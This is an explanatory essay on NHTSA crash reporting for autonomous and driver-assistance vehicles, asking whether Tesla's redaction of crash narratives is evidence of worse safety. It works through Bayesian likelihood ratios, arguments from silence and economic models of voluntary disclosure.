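# Does withheld crash data mean worse safety? Inference from silence in disputes over autonomous vehicles

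## What do companies report, and what do they withhold?

Most of what the American public knows about crashes of self-driving cars comes from the companies that build and run them. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires those companies to report certain crashes and posts most of each report on its website. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep a few parts of a report confidential. They also hold plenty of data that they aren't routinely required to disclose, including the number of miles their cars have driven. Opacity here means a company's choice to withhold safety data from the public, which critics often take as a sign that the data look bad.

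The dispute is mostly about Tesla and Waymo. Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, and for most of the following year it blacked out the written account of every robotaxi crash it reported. To judge whether it did so because the accounts were damning, readers need to know what Tesla had to file, what it was allowed to black out, and what its rivals did under the same rules.

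### Robotaxis and driver assistance

Tesla has two driving automation products, which fall under different reporting rules. NHTSA uses terms from SAE International, an engineering organization that classifies driving automation by level.

Level 2 driver-assistance software can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and stays responsible. Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, and so is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, despite its name. Private owners do most of the driving in cars with these systems.

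An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task. The term covers Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person on standby while it stays within its operational design domain, the places and conditions it was designed for. Robotaxis are designed to be Level 4. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body.

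A system counts as an ADS under NHTSA's definition whether or not a safety operator is present, and a prototype counts if its developer intends it to become an ADS. So Tesla's Austin robotaxis fall under the ADS rules even though they carried a safety monitor, an employee on board who could intervene. The same model of car falls under the Level 2 driver-assistance rules when a private owner uses FSD.

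Some companies also employ remote operators, who advise the car from elsewhere or, at some of these companies, drive it. In July 2026, the electric vehicle news site Electrek (2026) counted 22 Tesla ADS crash reports. One was the first to list a remote operator as the driver, and the rest listed someone in the vehicle or left the field blank.

### The Standing General Order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The order applies only to the companies that NHTSA names in it, 106 of them by May 2026, from Ford and Toyota to suppliers such as Nvidia. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report crashes under it.

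The current text is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025. A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, and if the crash was serious enough:

- For both kinds of system, the company has five calendar days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car.
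- For an ADS, a crash after which any vehicle needed towing also goes in within five days.
- For an ADS, lesser crashes with property damage go into a report due on the 15th of the next month. The damage must be likely to exceed $1,000, unless the ADS car was the only vehicle involved or was the one that struck something, in which case any damage will do.

A company must file a federal report if its robotaxi dents itself on a bollard, but Tesla does not have to file one if a private car running FSD does the same. A reportable "crash" includes cases where the car touched nothing but contributed to someone else's collision, for instance by braking. The company's duty to report starts when it has "notice" of a crash, which can come from a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company has not verified it. The penalty for failing to report fully or truthfully is up to $27,874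 per violation per day, with a ceiling of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

A company can claim only three fields in each report as confidential business information: the name or version of the automation software, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the crash narrative, a free-text account of what happened. NHTSA ruled out such claims for the other fields, reasoning that police and public crash databases already make that sort of information widely available.

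To claim that the software version or the operating-domain field is confidential, a company ticks a box, and the public copy shows a redaction notice. For the narrative, it must also put brackets around the words it wants hidden, and NHTSA tells companies to tailor such claims narrowly. The company then sends the agency's chief counsel a separate request with its reasons. If the claim is properly filed, the information is withheld from the first day until the chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid, according to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

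NHTSA receives the full text of each crash narrative, including anything the company has blacked out in the public version. Journalists, researchers and rival companies cannot see the blacked-out text, and NHTSA says it cannot release confidential material to state governments either. Texas officials therefore could not have got from NHTSA the words that Tesla had blacked out about crashes in Austin. NHTSA does act on the reports it reads. According to the law firm Covington (2026), it opened an investigation into Avride, another operator, on May 6, 2026, after reviewing the company's crash reports and footage of several incidents in Texas.

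### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 amendment loosened the order's reporting requirements. NHTSA replaced the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes with the five-day one, stopped requiring monthly filings from companies with nothing to report, eliminated most duplicate crash reports, and cut some fields from the form. It also added the $1,000 threshold. Before that, IIHS notes, a company had to file a report if a driverless car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

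The new threshold is the change that matters most when comparing companies. NHTSA designed it to exclude many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary car. All the robotaxi crashes Tesla has reported date from July 2025 or later, so they fall under the narrower rule, while Waymo's record includes crashes from both before and after the change.

Consumer Reports (2025), the product-testing and advocacy group, objected that the amendment exempted companies from some reports they previously had to make and did little about underreporting. But Covington calls the changes modest. The option to black out a narrative predates the amendment, going back to 2021.

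In 2026 NHTSA needed White House approval to keep collecting the reports. It invited comments and received fourteen, many of which asked for more data. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA said it would keep the order "in its current form" and declined to require mileage, near misses or outside verification. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects that was not built for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. It can ask for a company's mileage during an investigation. The agency is also planning a regulation to make the order permanent, so these questions may well come up again.

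### Who discloses what

Waymo publishes the most. It lists its driverless mileage on a web page, 271.3 million miles through June 2026, broken down by city: about 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. It also provides a downloadable list of the federal report numbers behind its crash figures, so outsiders can look up each crash in NHTSA's files and see how Waymo classified it. It states which crashes it leaves out of its comparisons with human drivers, such as those in which nothing touched the Waymo car. However, Waymo counts the mileage itself and publishes it on a page meant to show that its cars are safe.

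Most other operators publish their crash narratives but not their mileage. They tend to redact little from the narratives. Avride, for example, redacted only two street names from one narrative, which describes a red Ford reversing into Avride's stopped car and driving off.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was the only company in the market to redact the details of all its robotaxi crashes. Tesla ended the practice that May, when it refiled its reports with all 17 narratives visible (Electrek, *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*).

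The change did not reach Tesla's driver-assistance reports, a far larger set. Lambert (2026), Electrek's editor-in-chief, found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla redacts 99.9% of the narratives in those reports, and the software version and operating-domain fields in virtually all of them. Those are the only three fields NHTSA lets companies withhold. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact essentially none of their narratives. By Lambert's count, Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of all driver-assistance reports, nearly 4,000 crashes, so the public cannot read an account of most of the crashes in that file. Lambert does not treat the count itself as damning, since Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with such systems than other companies' drivers do. Cars that send more data to their manufacturer also produce more reports.

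In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a March 9 letter to NHTSA about material on eight reported incidents, Tesla claims that releasing the material would cause "substantial competitive harm" by exposing what its software can do, what data its cars record and how it investigates incidents. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal questioned NHTSA's acceptance of such claims in a June 2026 letter, asking why the agency lets Tesla redact all the details when its chief counsel appears to have the power to refuse (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

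The whole industry, Waymo included, withholds how often remote staff step in to help its cars. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies for this figure in February 2026. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* and told NHTSA in a letter that the companies had refused to disclose it. According to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*, Waymo and May Mobility called the figure confidential business information, and Tesla's reply left out the question. Anyone who infers worse safety from Tesla's redactions has to decide whether the same inference applies to Waymo's refusal.

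### Three different gaps

At least three things are missing from what companies report, though people tend to say "Tesla hides its data" or "the companies hide their data" as if there were only one. Disclosing one would not supply the others.

When a company withholds a crash narrative, the crash stays on the record without its explanation. The narrative of a Tesla robotaxi crash from October 2025 was blacked out, but the remaining fields showed roughly where and when the crash happened and how badly anyone was hurt. They also showed that it was night, that the robotaxi was moving at 18 mph, and that its right side and the front right of an unidentified object or vehicle had come into contact. They did not show which hit the other. Lambert has used similar details (city, month, vehicle, speed, time of day) to match blacked-out driver-assistance reports to fatal crashes in the local news.

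Missing exposure data is a different problem, which even candid crash narratives can't fix. Exposure means the miles driven, and without it a crash count can't be turned into a rate. IIHS went through the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and picked out the crashes serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have told the police. It found 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise (General Motors' robotaxi company) and 10 for Zoox (Amazon's). IIHS had mileage only for Waymo, so it couldn't calculate rates for the other two or tell whether Cruise was more dangerous than Zoox or had just driven more.

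Companies also publish some figures without saying what they cover. Around January 2026 Tesla released a figure for its robotaxi mileage, which Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* compared with the nine crashes then on file. In *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, tried to work out which miles the figure covered. Tesla was also running a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with a driver behind the wheel, and Reeves at first assumed that the total included it. Subtracting those miles left 135,562 in Austin, while a crowdsourced tracker put the Austin figure at 456,099. With nine crashes, the lower figure gives about one crash every 15,000 miles and the higher figure about one every 51,000.

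Reeves later changed his mind and concluded, from a Tesla executive's remark on an earnings call, that the published mileage total had never included California. The denominator for the crash rate was still uncertain, because some Austin rides had a safety driver in the driver's seat. Crashes on those rides are not in the ADS data, and outsiders do not know how many miles to subtract for them. Tesla could have cleared up most of this by stating in one sentence what the total included.

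### Two readings of the same redactions

In February 2026, the public could see a few basic facts about each of nine Tesla robotaxi crashes, but Tesla had redacted all nine narratives. Reeves, who admits to being a Tesla skeptic and a "Waymo superfan", guessed that Tesla must feel it had "a lot to hide". He reasoned that the details other operators publish typically clear the company, as in Avride's account of the reversing Ford. If a narrative usually helps the company that files it, a company that redacts every one may be doing so because its own would not help. He did not think Tesla deserved the benefit of the doubt.

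Electrek also looked at other operators' crashes but drew a different conclusion. It had criticized the redactions, writing that Tesla "abuses the right to redact". But most of Waymo's crashes seemed to be the fault of other drivers, many of whom had rear-ended a Waymo car, and Electrek noted that the same could be true of Tesla's, though nobody could know while the narratives stayed hidden. In May 2026, once it could read the narratives, the site said it had "always suspected" that most of the crashes were not the system's fault, a stronger claim than the possibility it had raised earlier.

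Reeves and Electrek did not differ much about the crashes themselves. Reeves assigned Tesla a share of the blame for each of the nine, conceding that most of the numbers were guesses. The shares added up to 3.45 out of nine, so even he expected that more than half of the blame lay with other road users. He still counted the redactions against Tesla, while Electrek treated them as a reason nobody could tell who was at fault.

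## How far should a silence move one's estimate?

The disagreement between Reeves and Electrek depends on two probabilities that neither quantified: how likely a company with unsafe cars is to redact its crash narratives, and how likely a company with safe cars is to do the same. A redaction is good evidence of danger if the unsafe company is much more likely to redact, but it is no evidence if both are equally likely to.

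### Bayes' rule applied to a redaction

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. To take account of a redaction, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds that the system is unsafe, after the redaction = odds before × P(company redacts, if unsafe) ÷ P(company redacts, if safe)

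Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.30 that a company's system is worse than human drivers ("unsafe" for short). They think that an unsafe company would redact with probability 0.9, and that a safe company would do so with probability 0.6, perhaps because its lawyers prefer it. These numbers are invented, as are the others in the calculations below, because nobody has measured them for robotaxi companies. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so redaction raises the odds that the company is unsafe from 0.43 to 0.64, which is a probability of about 0.39.

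In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 30 are unsafe. Of those 30, 27 redact their crash narratives, as do 42 of the 70 safe companies. So 69 companies redact, and 27 of them, or 39%, are unsafe. Most of the companies that redact are safe because most companies were safe to begin with and safe ones redact fairly often.

Now suppose that a safe company would redact with probability 0.1. Only 7 safe companies then redact, alongside the same 27 unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is 9, and the estimate rises to 27 out of 34, about 0.79.

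| Probability that a safe company redacts | Likelihood ratio of a redaction | Estimate after a redaction | Estimate after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The unsafe company redacts at the same rate in every row, so all the variation comes from the safe company's rate. A critic who argues that a company with damning narratives would black them out is probably right, but this addresses only the unsafe company's rate, and the safe company's is easy to overlook. If safe companies redact 60% of the time, raising the unsafe company's rate from 90% to 100% increases the likelihood ratio only from 1.5 to 1.67. With the unsafe company's rate at 90%, the critic has to believe that a safe company would redact less than about 39% of the time to move the estimate from 0.30 to above one half.

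If Reeves is right that published narratives typically clear the operator, a safe company would rarely redact, so the denominator of the fraction is small. The denominator is larger if, as Tesla claims, publication would help its competitors, because a safe company would have the same secrets to protect.

### Disclosure has to count too

The last column of the table follows from the same assumptions. If safe companies redact 60% of the time, they disclose 40% of the time, compared with 10% for unsafe ones. Of the 100 imaginary companies, 31 disclose, and 3 of those are unsafe. Even before anyone read the narratives, disclosure would therefore have cut the estimate to about 0.10.

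Weight the two possible results by how likely they are, and they average out to the starting point: 0.69 × 0.39 + 0.31 × 0.10 = 0.30. This always happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, named the principle in a 2007 blog post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

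The left-hand side is today's estimate, and the right-hand side is the average of the two estimates one might hold tomorrow. Someone who expects to be more suspicious of a company tomorrow, whatever it does, should already be more suspicious today.

Yudkowsky's example of people breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Accusers took a woman's fear as proof of guilt, but they also took her calm as proof, because witches were supposed to put on a bold front. Anyone watching a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, and it might have sounded reasonable.

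Critics of robotaxi companies can make the same mistake by treating Tesla's redactions as a sign of danger and Waymo's published mileage as mere marketing. If withholding counts against a company, publishing has to count at least a little in its favor, even though Waymo's safety page may well be marketing. Anyone who raised their estimate of the danger while Tesla's robotaxi narratives were redacted should have lowered it when the company refiled all 17 in May 2026, before considering what the narratives described. How far to lower it depends on why Tesla refiled them. An unsafe company might also publish under enough pressure, so publishing under pressure is less reassuring than publishing voluntarily.

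Redaction and disclosure need not move the estimate by the same amount. In the example with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, redaction is the more likely outcome and raises the estimate by 9 percentage points, while disclosure lowers it by 20. A critic who was already sure that Tesla would redact can't learn much when it does.

### When absence of evidence counts

Logicians since John Locke have tended to treat the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, yet scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, use Bayes' rule to explain how both can be right, since some absences are informative and others are not.

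Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the example of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin to explain when an absence is informative. Tracks are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has, so someone who looks for tracks and finds none should think a visit less likely. This holds only if the person was uncertain about the visit beforehand, actually looked, and takes into account everything else they know. If a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, there will be no tracks whether or not a bear came, so their absence is not evidence either way.

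Stephens adds that this reasoning gives the direction of the change but not its size, which can be tiny. Stephens mentions similar work by the philosopher Elliott Sober on missing fossils, which illustrate the problem. Suppose searchers have a 1% chance of finding an intermediate fossil if two species share an ancestor, and a 0.1% chance if they don't. Finding one would multiply the odds of a shared ancestor by ten, while failing to find one would reduce them by less than 1%.

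Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that an absence can count even when people did not strongly expect to find something. Scientists who study the distant past rarely have such expectations, but they appeal to absences anyway. Brewer thinks they are entitled to, because it helps them investigate related hypotheses. Bayes' rule doesn't require a strong expectation either. In the first worked example, a safe company discloses only 40% of the time, and a redaction still raises the estimate somewhat. But Brewer's point about investigation suits the Tesla case, because a weak signal can be a good reason to find out why the narratives are hidden even if it is too weak to support a conclusion about the cars.

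Historians meet the same problem when a chronicler does not mention an event. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) lists three conditions, collected by John Lange in 1966, for inferring from such a silence that the event did not happen: a document survives that does not mention the event, its author meant to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked this one. Lange still considered the argument suggestive at best. NHTSA's crash file comes closer to meeting these conditions than most chronicles do, because the order requires companies to report every qualifying crash they have notice of. If a robotaxi crash is missing from the file, that is some evidence that it did not happen. When a crash is in the file but its narrative is redacted, outsiders know that the crash happened and that somebody wrote an account of it.

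The philosopher Timothy McGrew broke the historian's argument from silence into three steps and assigned a probability to each. As Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence* (2018), the method multiplies three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it had happened, that the author would have recorded it after noticing it, and that the record would have survived and reached modern historians. Modest doubts at each step can greatly weaken the argument. The author's silence raises the probability that the event never happened from 0.5 to 0.79 if each of the three probabilities is 0.9, but to less than 0.6 if each is 0.67.

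Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, studies an everyday version of this inference in a 2011 chapter, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme poverty had fallen sharply around the world, because he thought he would have heard about it. Poverty had fallen, but the news had drawn little coverage. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's conditions for this reasoning to be reliable. There must be a source that covers the subject reliably, it must have had enough time to report and stayed silent, and the listener must be in a position to notice a report. Under the timing condition, an empty crash file after a new robotaxi service's first week means little, because companies have until the 15th of the following month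 to report a minor crash.

These accounts set much the same requirements for treating a company's silence as evidence. The data must exist, the company must hold them, and it would probably have released them if they were good. Tesla's redacted narratives plainly meet the first two requirements, so the dispute is about whether a safe Tesla would have released them. Other kinds of data may not meet the first two. Suppose a safe company has a 0.8 chance of having compiled a usable count of its near misses and, if it has one, a 0.5 chance of publishing a good count. It will then stay silent 60% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for silence can't exceed 1.67, even if every unsafe company stays silent.

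All seven companies refused to give Senator Markey their figures on remote help, so the refusals don't help distinguish Waymo from Tesla. They may still be some evidence that the figures look bad across the industry, if companies with good figures would have been glad to publish them.

### The rule behind the silence

In another 2007 post, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines someone hired to argue that a box contains a diamond. The arguer may not lie but can choose which facts to mention. Yudkowsky asks what a listener should conclude from true statements chosen to persuade them.

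Yudkowsky answers with the example of a coin that favors either heads or tails by two to one, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The same report supports different estimates depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had settled on those three flips beforehand and would have reported them either way, the chance that the coin favors heads is about 89%. If the speaker is listing every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is only about 6%. If the speaker always names three heads when there are at least three, it is about 59%.

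A reader of the crash file needs to know how a company decides what to redact. If it redacts only the narratives that make it look bad, each redaction is a bad sign for that crash. If it redacts every narrative, the narrative of any particular crash would be missing however the crash had happened, so its absence is not evidence about that crash.

Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. Waymo chooses what goes on its safety page, but the mileage and crash list there are still evidence, and outsiders can check the crashes in NHTSA's file.

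The rule also includes what a company would do instead of staying silent. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) models a source who wants an audience to believe a claim. The source states the claim if they think it is true, but if they think it is false, they lie when the consequences of lying would be minor and stay silent when those consequences would be serious. Silence is therefore most informative from a source who knows the facts, has a stake in them and would face serious consequences for lying.

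To test whether people reason this way, the researchers told 325 participants about a politician who ignored a question on whether a tax reform had worked. Participants drew stronger conclusions from the finance minister's silence than from a junior politician's, and from silence in parliament, where lying was illegal, than from silence in the street. A separate group of 49 people supplied the starting beliefs for the model, which accounted for 98% of the variation in average answers across the eight scenarios.

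A second experiment, about a man who would not say whether a colleague had misbehaved, fitted the model less well. When the silent man was the colleague's enemy, participants drew stronger conclusions from his silence at a party than at an official inquiry, the opposite of what the model predicts. Young and his co-authors suspect that participants thought he was keeping quiet for fear of how other colleagues would react. They also note that the model would have to account separately for a genuine reason for silence, such as a court case. Such a reason makes a safe company more likely to keep quiet, and so weakens the inference from silence to worse safety.

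Federal crash reports fit the model's conditions fairly well. The company has investigated the crash or can, it wants to look safe, and NHTSA can fine it for an untruthful report. So a company with an embarrassing narrative has good reason to hide it and little freedom to make it sound better. The order's penalties do not cover a mileage figure on a company's website, so an unsafe company could publish a misleading figure instead of keeping quiet. Silence there is therefore a weaker sign of danger.

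### Counting the same silence twice

Someone might start with an estimate of 0.30, partly because the company has a reputation for secrecy, then multiply the odds by 1.5 for its redactions and arrive at 0.39. If the 0.30 already accounted for those redactions, this counts them twice. Without the redactions, the starting estimate would have been about 0.22, and counting them once would have raised it to 0.30. The error is larger with a likelihood ratio of 9, when the estimate should rise from about 0.05 to 0.30 but ends up at 0.79.

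Commenters on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* debated a version of this question. One proposed lowering the probability that the box holds a diamond as soon as the hired arguer begins to speak, to compensate for the biased case to come. Another asked what would happen if lightning killed the arguer before the first argument. The listener would have learned almost nothing about the box, so the estimate should still be about one half. The listener can allow for the bias when weighing the arguments, and shouldn't also lower the starting estimate.

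An analyst can also count one decision many times. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 for each of the nine robotaxi narratives that Tesla had redacted by February 2026 would give a combined ratio of about 38 and raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.94. That would make sense if Tesla had considered each crash separately. If it decided once to redact everything, the redactions are one piece of evidence, and the estimate is 0.39 whether the file holds nine redacted narratives or several thousand.

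### Candor and cars

A redaction is direct evidence of how a company handles information. It is evidence about the safety of the company's cars only to the extent that companies with more dangerous cars are more likely to redact data. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *The Bottom Line*, where the owners of two sealed boxes bid to hire someone to argue that their box contains a diamond. The arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more, because the contents of the boxes had no influence on it.

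The likelihood ratio of 1.5 can hide differences in why companies redact. Suppose half of the 100 companies have a blanket policy of redacting everything, and that this policy is unrelated to their safety. The rest read their narratives before deciding, and the unsafe ones redact with probability 0.8 and the safe ones with probability 0.2. Overall, unsafe companies still redact 90% of the time and safe ones 60% of the time. But of the 69 companies that redact, 50 do so because of a blanket policy. A redaction therefore raises the probability that a company has such a policy from 0.50 to 0.72, but raises the probability that its cars are unsafe only from 0.30 to 0.39. If an outsider then learns that the company has a blanket policy, the estimate that its cars are unsafe should return to 0.30. If the company turns out to decide case by case, the estimate should rise to 0.63.

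Tesla looks more like a company with a blanket policy, since it blacked out nearly all its driver-assistance narratives as well as the robotaxi ones. The policy could still count against Tesla, because a company might adopt one if it expects its narratives to look bad, and GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota manage without one. But the evidence would then be Tesla's decision to adopt the policy, which it may have made because of its driver-assistance software, before it had any robotaxis.

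Secrecy is a good reason to put less trust in what a company says about itself, but that is different from believing the opposite. Suppose we put the probability that a company's cars are unsafe at 0.30, and the company then announces that they are safer than human drivers. If it is candid enough that it would be only a fifth as likely to say so with unsafe cars as with safe ones, the estimate falls to about 0.08. If it is less candid, and would be four-fifths as likely, the estimate falls only to about 0.26. If it would make the announcement regardless, the estimate stays at 0.30, and distrust of the announcement can't by itself push it higher.

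## When does silence imply the worst?

The calculations so far assumed how often safe and unsafe companies stay silent. Economists have tried to derive those rates from what a company gains or loses by publishing. They start from a result called unraveling, which holds that under certain conditions every company except the worst will publish its data, so a silent company must be the worst. The classic statements are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

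### How unraveling works

Suppose five robotaxi companies have safety scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, where higher means safer. The public knows the five scores but not which company has which. Each company knows its own score, can prove it for free, and wants to look as safe as possible.

1. If all five stay silent, the public can only credit each with the average, 0.5. The company with 0.9 does better by publishing.
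2. The other four now average 0.4, so the company with 0.7 publishes.
3. The remaining three average 0.3, so the company with 0.5 publishes.
4. The last two average 0.2, so the company with 0.3 publishes.
5. Only the company with 0.1 remains, and the public can work out its score whether it publishes or not.

The order doesn't matter much (the company with 0.7 would also have gained by publishing at the first step). The result holds because the best member of any silent group with differing scores is above the group's average, and so would rather publish. A silent group can therefore last only if all its members have the same score.

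The argument also works with a single seller, as in Grossman's example of a box that could hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet or be vague but may not lie. If the seller states that the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they should assume the box is empty. Buyers can reason this way without past experience of the seller, by asking what a seller with a better box would have said.

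In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and is allowed to hide any of them but not to misstate them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything hidden is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

Under Grossman's theorem, a safe company would never stay silent, so the likelihood ratio from the previous section has no upper limit and a single silence shows that a company is unsafe. Grossman concluded that the law need not force sellers to disclose where disclosure is free. But he urged "extreme caution" about that conclusion where disclosure is costly, because the theorem then fails.

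### What the result assumes

Unraveling needs all of these conditions:

- Publishing costs the company nothing.
- Outsiders can check what the company publishes, so it can't get away with lying.
- Everyone knows that the company has the data. Milgrom admits that his buyer must be able to verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know."
- Everyone agrees on what counts as safer, so that all companies fit on one scale.
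- The audience is skeptical about silence and reads published data correctly.
- The audience learns about the company's safety only from the company.
- The company decides whether to publish after seeing its results, and cares only about looking safe.

If the second condition fails and nobody can check a score, every company will claim a perfect one. The claims are then worthless, the public goes back to assuming that every company is average, and staying silent looks no worse than making a claim. Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A client can't easily check how good a lawyer is, but the lawyer can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. Buyers can observe the result even when they can't observe the quality, and in Grossman's model they treat any seller who offers less than a full warranty as a bad risk.

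An example with many companies shows what the other conditions contribute. The companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the average is 0.5. The bottom 30% count as unsafe, which matches the starting estimate of 0.30 in the earlier examples.

### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out what happens if a company bears a fixed cost c when it publishes. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) explain in *Random Disclosure Costs* that this can be the expense of verifying the data or the harm from competitors, regulators or customers seeing them. A cost of 0.2 means that publishing hurts the company as much as a drop of 0.2 in the score the public gives it.

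Suppose that companies below some cutoff t stay silent. Since the scores run evenly from 0 to 1, the silent companies average t/2. A company exactly at the cutoff is worth t − c to itself if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't, and it must be indifferent between the two:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

When the cost of publishing is c = 0.2, companies that score below 0.4 stay silent, and their average score is 0.2. A company that scores 0.35 would net only 0.15 by publishing, so it stays silent and accepts a public estimate of 0.2, which is below its true score. Three-quarters of the 40% of companies that stay silent are unsafe, so silence raises the estimated probability that a company is unsafe from 0.30 to 0.75. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no company publishes and silence carries no information.

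In this model every silent company is less safe than every company that publishes. That stops being true if the cost varies from company to company and outsiders can't see it, which is the case Bertomeu and his co-authors study. Say that publishing is free for half the companies and costs the other half 0.4, so that the average cost is still 0.2. If the public credits a silent company with a score of P, the first half publish above P and the second half only above P + 0.4. P must also equal the true average of everyone who stays silent:

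P × (2P + 0.4) = ½ × [P² + (P + 0.4)²], so P² = 0.08 and P ≈ 0.28

The two cutoffs are therefore 0.28 and 0.68, so a company scoring 0.6 may well stay silent while one scoring 0.3 publishes. Silence raises the probability that a company is unsafe to 0.60, compared with 0.75 when all companies faced the same cost.

Bertomeu and colleagues show that even when disclosure has a fixed cost, every company can still end up disclosing if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. A mediocre company will then accept the cost to avoid being mistaken for one of the worst.

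Hiding data can also cost a company money. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives the example of Honda, which NHTSA fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. If hiding costs more than publishing, and everyone knows the company has the data, it discloses everything. Redacting a crash narrative under a valid confidentiality claim carries no such fine, so publishing the narrative may cost the company more than hiding it.

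Kartik and his co-authors also ask how one company's disclosures affect another's when both have evidence on the same question, such as whether driverless cars in general are safe. A company that expects others to publish more will publish less itself if publishing is costly, but more if hiding evidence is costly. So a company's silence while its rivals publish doesn't necessarily mean that its own evidence is bad.

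*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that companies volunteer less good news when they risk litigation for hiding bad news. Under those conditions, a company's silence may mean that it has no bad news it is obliged to reveal.

### When the company may have no data

Ronald Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied a different obstacle. In their models, a company has verifiable data only with probability p, and a company without data can't prove that it has none. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unraveling fails throughout this family of models, because a company with bad data can pretend to have none.

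Make publishing free again, and suppose that companies with data below a cutoff t hide them. The silent group then has two parts. A share 1 − p of all companies have no data, and they average 0.5 because lacking data is unrelated to safety in this model. Another share, p × t, are hiding bad data and average t/2. A company at the cutoff is indifferent if its own score equals the average of the whole silent group:

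t = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) ÷ [1 + √(1 − p)]

| Probability of having data | Cutoff, and average score of the silent | Share of companies that are silent | Share of the silent that are hiding data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

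At p = 0.5 the cutoff is almost the same as with a publishing cost of 0.2, but the silent companies average 0.41 rather than 0.20 because they include some excellent ones with no data to publish. Silence raises the estimated probability that a company is unsafe only from 0.30 to 0.42. At p = 0.9 most silent companies are withholding data, and the estimate rises to 0.78.

When publishing is free, the cutoff falls toward zero and unraveling returns as p approaches 1. A publishing cost keeps the cutoff above zero even if outsiders are certain that the company has the data. *Random Disclosure Costs* gives an equation that combines the two obstacles. With a cost of 0.2, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the cutoff from 0.49 to 0.41, and at p = 1 it is still 0.40.

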